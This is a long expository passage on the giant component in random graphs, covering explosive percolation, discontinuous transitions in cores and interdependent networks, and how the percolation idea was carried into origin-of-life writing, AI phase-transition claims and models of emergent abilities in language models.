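Two networks with the same degrees can still have different thresholds. In *Are randomly grown graphs really random?*, Callaway, Hopcroft and colleagues studied a network that gains one vertex at every step and, with probability δ, an edge between two vertices picked at random, so the average degree is 2δ. They compared it with a static random graph with the same share of vertices of each degree. The static graph has its threshold at δ = 1/4, as the Molloy–Reed condition predicts, and above it the giant component's share of the vertices grows linearly at first. The growing network has a giant component from δ = 1/8, where the average degree is only 1/4. Older vertices have had more time to collect edges, and many of these edges lead to other old vertices, forming a well-connected core.

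The giant component emerges far more gently in the growing network. Callaway and colleagues found numerically that its share of the vertices is close to e^(−a/√(δ − 1/8)) just above the threshold, for some positive constant a. All derivatives of this curve are zero at the threshold, so it has no corner there. Physicists call such a transition infinite-order. When δ is 0.01 past the threshold, the giant component holds 2.6 per cent of the vertices in the static graph, but only about one in 80,000 in the growing network, according to a numerical solution of Callaway and colleagues' equation. The average size of the finite component around a random vertex does jump in the growing network, from 2 to 4 at the threshold.

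### Choosing between two edges

In 2000 the computer scientist Dimitris Achlioptas suggested drawing two random candidate edges at each step and adding only one of them, according to a fixed rule. He asked whether some rule could delay the giant component. Tom Bohman and Alan Frieze soon showed that a simple rule delays it. Their rule adds the first edge if that edge joins two isolated vertices, and otherwise adds the second.

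Theirs is a bounded-size rule, which means that all components above some fixed size K count as equal (here K is 1). Riordan and Warnke (2017), in *The phase transition in bounded-size Achlioptas processes*, proved that every such rule gives the same kind of transition as the Erdős–Rényi process. If the threshold is at t_c edges per vertex, the largest component has about

- Cε^(−2) log(ε³n) vertices when the graph has (t_c − ε)n edges;
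- aεn vertices when it has (t_c + ε)n edges.

These formulas hold when ε tends to zero but ε³n tends to infinity. The rule affects only the constants t_c, C and a, which are 1/2, 1/2 and 4 in the Erdős–Rényi process. The critical window still spans on the order of n^(2/3) edges. Physicists say models that agree in this way belong to the same universality class.

This is partly because the components that matter near the threshold are far larger than the cut-off K, so the rule treats them all the same. Any two of them still merge at a rate proportional to the product of their sizes.

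### The explosive-percolation episode

The product rule has no cut-off. For each of two candidate edges, it multiplies the sizes of the two components the edge would join, then adds the edge with the smaller product. If one edge would join components of 3 and 16 vertices and the other would join two components of 2 vertices each, the products are 48 and 4, and the rule adds the second edge. Béla Bollobás suggested it as the rule most likely to delay the giant component.

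Achlioptas, D'Souza and Spencer (2009), in *Explosive Percolation in Random Networks*, reported that this limited amount of choice makes the transition discontinuous. In their simulations of graphs with up to about 60 million vertices, the largest component grew from √n to n/2 vertices after at most about 2n^(2/3) added edges. In the largest graphs, it grew from under 8,000 vertices to 30 million within about 310,000 edges, or about half a per cent of n. The Erdős–Rényi process needs nearly 12 million edges for the same growth.

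If the count kept growing like n^(2/3), it would become a vanishing share of n, and the giant component's share of the vertices would jump in the limit. In *Explosive percolation in random graphs*, a talk on the work, D'Souza extrapolated the start and end of the rise separately to infinite n and got 0.88814 and 0.88809 edges per vertex, practically the same point. Spencer put the jump at about 0.6 of all vertices but stressed that there was no mathematical proof.

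But other simulations soon showed that component sizes at the threshold followed power laws, as they do in continuous transitions. Da Costa, Dorogovtsev and colleagues (2010), in *"Explosive Percolation" Transition is Actually Continuous*, studied a related rule that favours small components even more. It draws two vertices and keeps the one in the smaller component, does the same with a second pair, and links the two it kept. In a simulation with two billion vertices, the giant component's share of the vertices still appeared to jump. They then solved the equations for an infinite network numerically and found that the share grows roughly as the 18th root of the distance past the threshold. The exponent is 0.0555, compared with 1 in the Erdős–Rényi process.

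An 18th root rises very steeply just past the threshold. Ignoring constant factors, the giant component would hold half the vertices only 0.000004 edges per vertex past that point. Da Costa and colleagues point out that in a network of 10^18 vertices, the first edge past the threshold would bring the share to about 10 per cent.

Grassberger, Christensen and colleagues (2011), in *Explosive Percolation is Continuous, but with Unusual Finite Size Behavior*, found another reason for the confusion. In the four processes they simulated, the distribution of the largest component's size had two peaks, normally a sign of a discontinuous transition. But the peaks moved closer together as the networks grew. *Continuity of the Explosive Percolation Transition* (2011) also concluded from simulations that the jump vanishes in the limit.

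None of this was a proof. Oliver Riordan and Lutz Warnke objected that da Costa and colleagues had assumed continuity and then shown only that the assumption was consistent with their equations. In 2011 they gave their own proof, and *Achlioptas process phase transitions are continuous* sets it out in full. The proof covers the product rule and every other rule that draws a fixed number of random vertices at each step and, if these all lie in different components, adds at least one edge between them.

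### Why these rules cannot produce a jump

A jump can happen only if a fixed share of the vertices first gathers in components that are large but not yet giant, so that a few more edges can join them all. Eric Friedman and Adam Landsberg called this a "powder keg". Riordan and Warnke used two facts about how long components last to show that a powder keg cannot build up.

Suppose that a share α of the vertices lies in components of at least k vertices. With probability α⁴, all four ends of the two candidate edges fall in this set. If they lie in four different components, either choice of edge merges two of these. There are at most αn/k components to merge, so under any rule for choosing the edge, this powder keg must produce a giant component within a constant multiple of n/(α³k) steps.

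However, components do not disappear too quickly. At each step, the probability that at least one of the four vertices falls in a given component of k vertices is at most about 4k/n. So the component has at least about an e^(−4), or 2 per cent, chance of remaining untouched for n/k steps.

Suppose that the largest component did leap from a vanishing share to a fixed share of the vertices. A small multiple of n/k edges before the leap, a fixed share of the vertices must already lie in components of at least k vertices, because so few edges could not join smaller pieces into the giant component. Most of these components cannot be much larger than k, or the giant component would form too early. A fixed share of the vertices must therefore lie in components of roughly k vertices, and a fixed part of that share must still be in such components at the moment of the leap.

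This holds for every fixed k, with the same minimum share. We can choose values of k far enough apart that no component counts twice. With enough of these values, the components at the moment of the jump would contain more than n vertices in total, which is impossible.

The proof rules out a jump but not an extremely steep rise. It shows that growth to a share x takes at least a fixed fraction of n edges, but for the product rule this guaranteed fraction shrinks like the inverse of a double exponential in 1/x³ as x decreases.

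Simulations of feasible size could hardly have settled the question. D'Souza and Nagler (2015), in *Anomalous critical and supercritical phenomena in explosive percolation*, report that under the product rule the largest increase in the giant share from any single edge shrinks only like n^(−0.065). Making the network a thousand times larger reduces this increase by 36 per cent, and reducing it tenfold requires a network about 10^15 times larger. So the product rule does produce large leaps in any real network, even though the limiting curve is continuous.

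The theorem also depends on keeping the number of candidates fixed. According to D'Souza and Nagler, a discontinuous transition becomes possible if the number of candidate edges grows with n at all, even as slowly as log log n, which is only about 3 for a billion vertices. A transition that starts continuously can also have jumps later. They describe a rule that draws three vertices and prefers to merge components of similar size. The giant component emerges continuously, but because it can't absorb smaller components, these merge with one another until one overtakes it. The largest component's share of the vertices then jumps repeatedly, at points that vary from run to run however large the network is.

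### Rules and weights that do produce a jump

The "half-restricted" process studied by Panagiotou and colleagues produces a true jump. Each new edge joins a vertex drawn from the whole graph to one drawn from a restricted set, the βn vertices in the smallest components, where n is the number of vertices in the graph and β is a fixed fraction. As long as small components contain at least βn vertices, no edge can join two large components, so large components become more numerous without merging. Once small components contain fewer than βn vertices, large components enter the restricted set and can merge. A giant component with almost (1 − β)n vertices (almost half the graph when β = 0.5) then forms as only a vanishing fraction of n edges are added.

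This rule requires ranking all the vertices by component size at every step, whereas the product rule requires only the sizes of four components. In simulations on 20 million vertices, the two processes have similar curves, although one transition is discontinuous and the other is not.

They also proved that a jump occurs if each new edge joins two components picked uniformly at random, so that large components are no more likely to be picked than small ones. For any fixed ε > 0, the largest component has only order log n vertices after (1 − ε)n edges, but the whole graph is connected after n − 1 edges.

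A Potts-weighted graph, named after a model of magnetism, has a jump for another reason. Take the probability of each graph in G(n,p), multiply it by a number q once for every component, and rescale the results so that they add up to one. With q = 1 this is G(n,p) itself, and larger values of q favour graphs with many components. The transition remains continuous for q up to 2. For q above 2, it is discontinuous, and the critical value of pn is

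2(q − 1) log(q − 1) / (q − 2).

At q = 2.5 the critical value is 2.43. Bollobás, Geoffrey Grimmett and Svante Janson showed in 1996 that the giant component starts with a fraction (q − 2)/(q − 1) of the vertices, which is one third here.

An edge between two components reduces the number of components by one, so it lowers the graph's weight by a factor of q. An edge inside a component causes no such reduction. Once a giant component exists, edges inside it are therefore about q times as likely as edges elsewhere, and they help to keep it connected. When q is 2.5, the average degree itself jumps from 0.97 to 1.14 at the critical point.

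The critical window here has a width of only order 1/n in pn. Inside it, as Spencer explains, the graph has either a giant component or only components of logarithmic size, and each outcome has a positive limiting probability. The distribution of the largest component's size therefore has two peaks that stay apart as n grows, unlike those that Grassberger and colleagues observed.

### Two networks at once

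The clearest discontinuous case requires only a small change to the equation for the giant component's share of the vertices. It uses two independent random graphs on the same n vertices, one with red edges and one with blue, each with average degree c. A joint component is a maximal set of vertices in which every pair is connected by both a red path and a blue path that stay inside the set.

Suppose that a giant joint component holds a share y of the vertices. A vertex has at least one red edge to it with probability 1 − e^(−cy), and at least one blue edge with the same probability. To belong to it, the vertex needs both, so

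y = (1 − e^(−cy))².

Solving this for c gives the average degree that each share would require:

| Share of vertices y | Average degree, one network | Average degree in each of two networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.005 | 10.54 |
| 10% | 1.054 | 3.80 |
| 25% | 1.151 | 2.77 |
| 50% | 1.386 | 2.456 |
| 51.2% | 1.401 | 2.455 |
| 80% | 2.012 | 2.81 |

With one network, a smaller share always requires fewer edges, so the giant component can grow smoothly from zero. With two, the required average degree falls as the share shrinks, reaches a minimum of about 2.455 at a share of 0.51, and then rises again. Below that minimum there is no positive solution, so the share jumps from zero to 0.51.

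A small joint component cannot sustain itself. At c = 2.4, about 2.4 per cent of vertices have a red edge to a given 1 per cent of the graph, and the same share have a blue one, but only 0.06 per cent have both. For any fixed c, the right-hand side of the equation is close to c²y² when y is small, which is much smaller than y.

Molloy proved that the largest solution of the equation gives the size of the giant joint component when the two graphs have equal average degrees. Jerrum and Makai (2019) extended this result to different average degrees in *The Size of the Giant Joint Component in a Binomial Random Double Graph*. Jerrum and Makai use a family tree in which each individual has an average of c red and c blue children. The share y is the probability that this tree contains an infinite subtree in which every member has a child of each colour.

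Just below the threshold, such subtrees can extend for many generations before they fail. At c = 2.4, the probability of finding one that is ten generations deep is 0.54. For twenty generations it is 0.42, for thirty 0.06, and for thirty-two 0.002. At c = 2.5, the probability instead settles at 0.62 as the depth increases.

Jerrum and Makai also show that, with high probability, every joint component is a single vertex, a pair, or a fixed share of the whole graph. Just below the threshold, the expected number of pairs is about three, regardless of the graph's size. The largest joint component therefore jumps from at most two vertices to about half the graph, without first growing through intermediate sizes.

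Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues had found the same transition in 2010 by a heuristic argument and simulations. They studied interdependent networks, in which a node fails if its partner in the other network does. When nodes fail at random in a single network with an average degree of 4, the giant component shrinks gradually and disappears once 75 per cent of them have failed. In an interdependent pair of such networks, the joint component still holds about 31 per cent of the original nodes when 38.6 per cent have failed, but it collapses with slightly more failures.

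### Cores

A similar jump can occur within a single random graph. The k-core is the largest set of vertices in which every vertex has at least k neighbours inside the set. Repeatedly deleting every vertex with fewer than k remaining neighbours leaves the k-core.

For the 3-core, let r be the probability that a vertex at the end of a random edge has at least two further neighbours that lead into the core. The number of such neighbours has a Poisson distribution with mean cr, so

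r = 1 − e^(−cr)(1 + cr).

This equation has no positive solution until c reaches about 3.35. At that point cr is 1.79, and a random vertex has at least three such neighbours with probability 0.27. The 3-core therefore contains 27 per cent of the vertices when it first appears, and the giant component already contains 96 per cent. Boris Pittel, Spencer and Nicholas Wormald proved this in 1996, along with the corresponding result for larger k.

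The 2-core, by contrast, grows continuously from c = 1, although its vertices also need more than one neighbour. A vertex at the end of an edge already has one neighbour in the core and needs only one more, so the equation is r = 1 − e^(−cr), the same as for the giant share. At c = 1.2 the 2-core holds about 5.5 per cent of the vertices.

Whether the transition is smooth or a jump therefore depends on how many further links a vertex needs once the search has reached it. If it needs only one, its chance of finding that link is proportional to the size of the structure, as long as the structure is small. Above a certain average degree, even a tiny structure can grow. In the 3-core and the joint component, a vertex needs two further links, and its chance of finding both is proportional to the square of the size. A small structure therefore loses vertices faster than it can replace them, and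 only a large one can last.

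## How did the giant component become a picture of sudden emergence in AI?

The giant component entered discussions of AI both through theories of the origin of life and through physicists who studied large computer systems in the 1980s. In 1960, Erdős and Rényi suggested that a random graph with several kinds of points and links might model more complex growth, even of "organic structures of living matter", but they did not develop the idea. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman later built a theory of the origin of life on random networks, and popular accounts of the giant component often borrow the illustration he used to explain it.

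### Buttons and threads

*Buttons and threads, or how to achieve criticality in a non-linear fashion* (2020) quotes Kauffman's version from a talk. In it, 10,000 buttons are spread on a hardwood floor, and someone repeatedly picks two at random, ties them together with red thread and puts them down. Now and then, the person lifts a button and counts how many others come up with it. At first it usually comes up alone. Later it brings a few others, and when there are about half as many threads as buttons, a few more threads tie the medium-sized clusters into one giant cluster. This is essentially the first of the two Erdős–Rényi models, with buttons for vertices and threads for edges.

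Kauffman proposed the collectively autocatalytic set to explain how chemicals could have begun to reproduce before genes existed. Such a set is a group of molecules that speed up one another's production. In Kauffman and Roli's (2024) definition, the last step in making each member must be catalysed by a molecule in the group or its food supply. No molecule has to copy itself. Kauffman and Roli date Kauffman's first model of such sets to 1971, although Bolognesi (2011), in *Giant Component in Random Graph*, dates the idea to 1995, the year of Kauffman's popular book *At Home in the Universe*.

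In 1986 Farmer, Packard and Kauffman simulated a simple chemistry of this kind. Its molecules are strings of the letters A and B up to a maximum length, and its reactions join two strings or cut one in two. Each string has the same small probability of catalysing each reaction. A string of ten letters has nine bonds, so it can be made from two shorter strings in nine ways. Raising the maximum length therefore adds reactions faster than molecules. If the maximum is 10, there are 2,046 strings and about 16,400 ways to join two of them into a third, or 8 ways per string. If the maximum is 20, there are 18 ways per string.

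Suppose the probability of catalysis is one in 100,000. A string then catalyses an average of 0.16 of these joining reactions when the maximum length is 10, 0.8 when it is 12 and 1.8 when it is 13. According to Kauffman and Roli, autocatalytic sets appear once each molecule catalyses between one and two reactions, so in this example they should appear at a maximum length of about 13.

Kauffman and Roli call this the same phase transition as the one in a random graph, but an autocatalytic set requires more than connected molecules. Suppose A catalyses the formation of B, B that of C, and C that of D. The four molecules are connected, but they form an autocatalytic set only if one of them, or something in the food supply, catalyses the formation of A, and if the ingredients for each molecule are available. Autocatalytic sets might therefore appear with a true jump, as the 3-core and the joint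 component do, but the theorem about the giant component does not determine whether they do.

An opinion piece in Physics Today argues that biological networks do not resemble random ones. It cites Uri Alon and coworkers, who compared small pieces of biological networks with pieces of random ones and found that a few particular structures are especially common in the biological networks.

### What the retellings leave out

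It is easy to see why the illustration caught on. The threads go on one at a time, every pair of buttons is equally likely to be joined, and nobody guides the process, yet a large cluster forms near a point that one can calculate beforehand. The plot also shows a striking rise. With 10,000 buttons, the largest cluster typically has about 60 buttons after 4,000 threads and about 3,100 after 6,000. The example is a very simple one for anyone who wants to show that order can arise without a designer, or that more of the same can produce something new.

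Retellings usually omit that the giant component starts small. With infinitely many buttons, the curve rises continuously from zero, but in the talk Kauffman said it would be a step function and compared the change to ice freezing. Kauffman and Roli also use the term "first-order phase transition", which in physics means a true jump. So does a 2011 retelling on the website of the public radio station WEKU, which applies the idea to economics.

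Some retellings also give figures that can be checked. In Freaky Trigger's *current mainstream explanations of evolution are all very well* (2003), which uses 1,000 buttons, the largest cluster shoots up to around 900 at about 500 threads. The equation for the giant share gives only about 310 buttons at 600 threads, and 900 at about 1,280. In an ArtsJournal post for arts managers, the buttons are so well connected at half as many threads as buttons that "you can't lift one button without moving a thousand". With 10,000 buttons, a cluster of a thousand takes about 5,270 threads, and nine out of ten buttons are still outside it.

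*Simplicity and the origin of life* (Prospect, 2004) describes the buttons more carefully, noting that growth slows after the rapid rise. But it then calls the emergence of the supercluster, and of life, an "all or nothing event" in which one or two more connections can make life inevitable and there are no halfway states. The largest cluster of buttons does pass through halfway states. At its fastest, it gains only about four buttons per thread on average, and after about 6,930 threads it contains half the buttons.

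The 2020 post that quotes Kauffman's talk applies it to the Covid-19 pandemic, with the warning that a single trip to a bar can "achieve criticality" and connect someone to the whole country. Such a trip may well link one person to an existing giant component, but it hardly changes the population's average number of contacts, on which the threshold depends.

The You On AI Field Guide's *Phase Transitions* applies the same mathematics to the AI economy. It lists random graphs with freezing water and magnets as systems that change discontinuously, and describes the graph as becoming connected above a critical density of edges. That threshold is higher than the one at which the giant component emerges. Tying all 10,000 buttons into one cluster takes about 46,000 threads, more than nine times as many as the giant component needs.

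### The 1987 prediction and its test

The second route began in AI research. In 1987 Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg, at the research centre Xerox PARC, predicted that large AI systems would change suddenly "from disjointed parts into coherent structures" when their connectivity passed a critical value. Luu (2017), in *Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence*, explains their model, in which one process in a computer sets off others, each of which sets off z more on average, and so on. This is the branching process that describes the search of a random graph, with z in place of the average degree c.

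Huberman and Hogg applied the model to programs that search for a goal in a tree of possible choices. Suppose each position offers ten branches, only one of them right, and the program has a rule of thumb that discards most of the wrong ones. If it discards 91 per cent of them, z is 0.9, and by the formulas Luu gives, the program examines about 460 positions on average to find a goal 100 levels down. If it discards 89 per cent, z is 1.1 and the average is about 680,000. At any fixed depth, the number of positions examined changes smoothly with the quality of the rule, but the change is steeper in deeper trees.

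Jeff Shrager, Hogg and Huberman tested the prediction that year in *Science*, on another kind of program. In a spreading-activation network, the nodes stand for items such as concepts, and an active node passes some of its activity to its neighbours. In Luu's account, the activities of all the nodes at step t form a list A(t), which follows the rule

A(t) = C(t) + (1 − γ)A(t − 1) + αR A(t − 1).

Here C is the input from outside, γ is the rate at which activity decays, R contains the strengths of the links, and α sets how much activity flows in from the neighbours. Theory predicts one threshold for growth and another for spread. Activity settles down if α/γ is below one and keeps growing if it is above one. How far it spreads depends on the average number of links per node, and in a very large network the spread becomes unlimited when that average passes one. If α/γ is above one but the average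 number of links is below one, activity grows for ever but stays in a small neighbourhood.

Each of the four experiments ran 25 trials on a network of 100 nodes, one of which received outside input. A trial ended when total activity changed by less than 0.001 in one step or exceeded a preset limit. The first two experiments varied the number of links from 20 to 100, which gave average degrees from 0.4 to 2.0. The predicted threshold was 50 links. The share of active nodes began to climb steeply above that number, and results varied most between trials near it. (Luu gives α = 0.4 and γ = 0.6 for these runs but describes them as cases in which activity grows, so the two values are probably swapped.) The other two experiments fixed the average degree, at 0.4 in one and 1.4 in the other, and varied α/γ. Total activity and the time to settle rose sharply around a ratio of one, again as predicted.

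Luu notes that the climb in the first two experiments was somewhat rounded because the network was finite. The theory of the critical window shows how much rounding to expect. For 100 vertices, Spencer's working range for the window runs from an average degree of 0.14 to 1.86, so nearly all of these networks were inside it. The large-graph formulas give rough estimates for the two ends of the experiments' range. With 20 links, activity that spreads through the source's whole component reaches 1.7 nodes on average. With 100 links, the source has about an 80 per cent chance of belonging to a component of about 80 nodes.

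The experiment supports the prediction that activity in a randomly linked network spreads much as random-graph theory implies. Luu finds this not too surprising, since the models are so similar to random graphs and percolation. But Shrager, Hogg and Huberman measured how far and how long activity spread, and did not test whether a better-connected network could do anything a sparser one could not. Their result therefore gives little support to the broader prediction about "coherent structures", if that phrase means new abilities.

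### Hard search problems

In *Where the Really Hard Problems Are* (1991), Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor cited the rapid growth of a random graph's largest component as one of several known phase transitions. They then turned to puzzles on random graphs, including finding a Hamilton circuit, a closed tour along the edges that visits every vertex exactly once. The theoretical threshold for such a tour is an average degree of about log n + log log n, or 8.8 for a thousand vertices, far above the threshold for a giant component.

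Cheeseman and colleagues generated 20 graphs at each setting and measured how long a standard search program took. The hardest cases clustered around the threshold. With few edges, the program soon ran into dead ends and could stop, and with many edges it soon found one of the many tours. In between, many near-solutions looked promising until the program had almost finished. Cheeseman and colleagues found similar peaks in search time when they tried to colour the vertices of a graph so that no two neighbours share a colour. *Stochastic Search and Phase Transitions* (Selman, 1995) describes the same pattern in terms of a critical ratio of constraints to variables.

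This work made "phase transition" a familiar term in AI, but the transitions it describes are sharp thresholds in the probability that a solution exists. They concern how hard a puzzle is for a given program, not whether a program suddenly gains an ability. The two lines of work are easy to confuse. For example, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) credits Huberman and Hogg with showing that problems are hardest near the boundary between solvable and unsolvable cases, which better describes what Cheeseman and colleagues found.

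### From connectivity to scale

Huberman and Hogg's 1987 prediction returned in the debate about language models when *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) cited them for the term "phase transition". Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and they use "phase transition" for the change between the two. In their plots, performance stays near chance up to some scale and then rises well above chance. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers.

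Wei and colleagues do not adopt Huberman and Hogg's mechanism. Huberman and Hogg's input was the number of links between processes, and they could calculate the threshold. Wei and colleagues plot performance against the amount of computation used in training. They identify no network that becomes connected, and they stress that one cannot predict the critical scale from smaller models. Their general definition of emergence comes from Jacob Steinhardt and goes back to the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay *More Is Different*.

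Wei and colleagues also warned that scoring only exact answers can make gradual improvement look sudden. On six of the tasks, a finer measure of the model's predictions improved even at sizes where the usual scores stayed close to chance. They thought this explained the jumps only in part, because some also appeared on multiple-choice tasks. The review *Emergence* (2025), which counts more than 5,500 citations of their paper, goes too far in crediting it with making talk of a phase transition "concrete and rigorous". Scores from a handful of model sizes can show a steep rise, but they are not enough to distinguish a jump from fast continuous growth. For explosive percolation, making that distinction took a proof.

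Other explanations of emergent abilities use different ideas. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) uses concepts from complexity science, including criticality and compression. *A non-ergodic framework for understanding emergent capabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) draws on Kauffman's later theory of the "adjacent possible", in which existing things combine to make new ones. The blog post *Why do LLMs have emergent properties?* compares gaining a new ability to ice melting and to a three-wheeled car getting its fourth wheel. It mainly argues that a model can do some tasks accurately only once it has enough parameters to spare for them.

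### The debate over discontinuous progress

The giant component is a standard example of emergence in complexity science, but not in the debate over whether AI progress will be discontinuous. That debate took much of its present form in 2008, when Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to improve itself would either soon run out of improvements or take off very rapidly. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes this argument at length. Yudkowsky's other main evidence was human evolution, where a small biological difference between humans and chimpanzees led to an enormous difference in ability.

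AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews arguments for a jump in progress near artificial general intelligence. These include arguments from evolution, self-improvement, the possibility that intelligence depends on one simple algorithm, and the ease of copying a finished system. AI Impacts finds none of them convincing but considers the question open. None of the arguments uses random graphs.

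The closest comparison is with a nuclear chain reaction, which *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* reports was common in early writing on the subject. Each fission sets off further fissions, so this is again a branching process. An AI whose improvements "fizzle out" is like a family that goes extinct, and one that keeps finding more improvements is like a family that survives. The nuclear comparison therefore has the same threshold at one as random-graph theory, but it doesn't require a graph or a giant component.

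The participants also define "discontinuous" differently from physicists. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses the word for a jump in either capability or its rate of change. The giant share would qualify in the second sense, because its slope jumps at the threshold. AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress it equals, and treats quantities that start from zero separately. The giant share would be treated separately because it is zero until the threshold.

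Some people interested in future AI knew of Kauffman's work. In 1997 Leitl, in *Kauffman in a nutshell (II)*, posted extracts from one of Kauffman's books to the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of radical technology, but the passage deals with the evolution of proteins. Few people have used the 1987 prediction in the debate itself. One is Scaruffi (2018), who is sceptical of superhuman AI. In *Intelligence is not Artificial*, he argues that exponentially faster computers need not become a different kind of thing, just as an ever faster car never becomes an elephant, and recommends Huberman and Hogg's approach as a better way to ask when a qualitative change might occur. He does not work out what would have to become connected, but researchers who have recently modelled language-model training as percolation do specify this.

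## What do percolation models of language-model abilities show?

The most detailed of these models is in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, by Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025). They trained small language models on an artificial language and found several points at which performance turned upward. They propose that one of these upturns happens when a random graph acquires a giant component. The graph's vertices are words, and an edge joins two words that have appeared together in a training sentence.

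### An artificial language

The language has a grammar, which fixes the order of the parts of speech, and rules about which words go together. It contains 900 entities (the subjects and objects of sentences) and 18,000 descriptive properties, split equally among ten classes, so each class has 90 entities and 1,800 properties. Every property is valid for all the entities in its class, much as any human could be tall, and for no others. But the training sentences pair each entity with only 15 per cent of its valid properties, or 270. Testing a model on the remaining pairs shows whether it has learned the class or only memorised pairs. Verbs have their own rules about which subjects and objects they can join.

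Lubana and colleagues trained a transformer (the standard network for language models) with only two layers. Each training step used 128 new sentences, so the number of steps also measures the amount of data. In 80 per cent of the training examples, the model had to write a valid sentence from nothing. In 10 per cent it had to put scrambled words back in order, and in the other 10 per cent it had to build a sentence around given words.

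The model learned the grammar within about 100 steps. At around 1,000 steps, its success rate on the verb rules rose from almost zero to perfect, and soon afterwards it improved suddenly at unscrambling and at building sentences around given words. Its success rate on descriptive properties stayed slightly above 10 per cent, about what guessing among ten classes achieves. That rate began to rise at around 10,000 steps and later reached 30 to 35 per cent, and the percolation model concerns only the start of this rise.

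After the turn, performance rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so each doubling of the data brought a similar gain. On a linear scale, this growth slows down.

Lubana and colleagues estimate that a model relying on memorised pairs could have scored about 15 per cent at that stage, or 20 per cent at best, and conclude that their model had begun to generalise. But this limit applies to a test in which someone else picks the pairs. A model that writes its own sentences could avoid mistakes by using only pairs it has seen. An earlier version, *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024), gives better evidence by comparing the probabilities that the trained model assigns to different sentences. Valid pairs that never occurred in training were almost as probable as familiar ones, while pairs that broke the rules became much less probable.

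### The threshold in a two-sided graph

Suppose the model has read that a woman can eat, that a student can eat and that a student can jump. A path then leads from "woman" through "eat" and "student" to "jump", although the model has never read that a woman can jump. Lubana and colleagues suggest that the model can infer such pairs once enough paths exist. When a giant component forms, paths connect a fixed share of the entities and properties in a class.

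Such a graph is called bipartite, or two-sided, because every edge joins an entity to a property. Let there be E entities and K properties, with an edge between each possible pair with probability p. A search that starts from an entity finds pK properties on average, and each of these leads to about pE further entities. Every two steps therefore multiply the number of entities by p²EK, and the search can keep going if this is above one. The threshold is

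p = 1/√(EK),

at which point the graph has about pEK = √(EK) edges. What equals one here is the product of the average degrees on the two sides. With 900 entities and 18,000 properties, the threshold is at about 4,025 edges, when an entity has 4.5 edges on average and a property 0.22. (No edges run between classes, but ten separate graphs with 90 entities and 1,800 properties each also need 4,025 edges in total.)

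Lubana and colleagues obtain the same threshold by a longer calculation and show that just above it the giant component's share grows linearly from zero, as in G(n,p). This continuous transition fits poorly with their definition of an emergent ability, which requires a discontinuous improvement on several tasks at once, at the moment when the model learns some regularity in the data. The curve they measured changes slope at the transition but doesn't jump, which is closer to their percolation model than to their definition.

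The growth after the turn fits less well. If a and b are the shares of entities and properties in the giant component, they satisfy

a = 1 − e^(−pKb) and b = 1 − e^(−pEa).

At twice the threshold number of edges, the model's giant component contains 96 per cent of the entities and 35 per cent of the properties. Measured performance rose far more slowly than this component grows.

### Do the turning points move as predicted?

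The control parameter is p, the share of pairs the model has seen. Lubana and colleagues assume that the number of edges grows in proportion to the number of training steps, so the turn should come after a number of steps proportional to √(EK). If E stays fixed, that number is proportional to √K.

They varied K from 14,800 to 38,800 and divided the number of steps by different powers of K, looking for the power that made all the curves turn at the same place.

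| Measure | Best power of K | Implied delay from the smallest K to the largest |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.5 | 1.6 times as many steps |
| Writing sentences: are the properties valid? | 0.5 | 1.6 times |
| Writing sentences: average probability of a valid property | between 0.5 and 1, nearer 0.5 | 1.6 to 2.6 times |
| Unscrambling descriptive sentences | 1.5 | 4.2 times |
| The same with 1,800 entities | 2 | 6.9 times |

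When the model writes its own sentences, the turning point moves about as predicted. The point at which it learns the verb rules doesn't move, as expected, because those rules don't involve descriptive properties. Unscrambling, however, follows a different power law. A separate fit to the turning points gives a power of 1.4, so the discrepancy doesn't come from judging the curves by eye. Lubana and colleagues suspect the model needs extra time to learn how to unscramble, but they leave the explanation to later work.

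The experiments tested how the turn moves but not where it should occur, though the reported figures allow a rough check. About a quarter of the sentences, or 32 per step, describe a property. At this rate the model sees 4,025 different pairs after about 126 steps, but the turn comes at around step 10,000.

Perhaps a pair must appear more than once in training before it counts as an edge. Lubana and colleagues assumed at least four appearances in their estimate of memorisation. If an edge needs four, and the sentences draw evenly on the 243,000 pairs used in training, the threshold moves to about 7,300 steps. This is much closer to the measured turn, but it changes the scaling. With more properties, each pair appears less often, so the threshold grows roughly like K^0.85. That exponent is doubtful, whereas requiring only one appearance gives the right exponent but puts the threshold in the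 wrong place. The experiments can't firmly distinguish the two exponents, because K varied by a factor of only 2.6. Over that range, the predicted delay grows by a factor of 1.6 if one appearance is enough and 2.3 if four are needed.

The prediction also assumes that the model can follow paths of any length. Lubana and colleagues note that the correspondence is exact only in that case. If the model could use only paths of three edges, like the one from "woman" to "jump", the number of edges needed to connect a fixed share of the pairs would grow like (EK)^(2/3), so the power of K would be 0.67.

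Anyone can build the graph of word pairs from the training sentences, but the claim that the network's knowledge follows the paths in this graph is an analogy. Lubana and colleagues say that they "analogize" the two and describe the agreement as a strong qualitative match. They use the phrase "qualitative theory" in a workshop version, *The Concept Percolation Hypothesis* (Lubana et al., 2024). They found it too difficult to measure which words belonged to the largest cluster inside the trained network, so they used accuracy and probability instead. For some of these measures, they also had to rescale the vertical axis to make the curves line up.

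### Skills and pieces of text

An earlier paper, *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023), also uses a random two-sided graph, but for a different purpose. Skills are on one side and pieces of text are on the other. Each text has edges to k randomly chosen skills needed to understand it.

Arora and Goyal start from the scaling laws, formulas fitted to experiments that relate a language model's prediction error to its size and the amount of training data. Part of this error is unavoidable, because even a perfect model could not always guess the next word. The rest falls by about half when both the model and the data grow tenfold. Arora and Goyal assume that this remaining error closely tracks the model's mistakes on multiple-choice questions about the texts.

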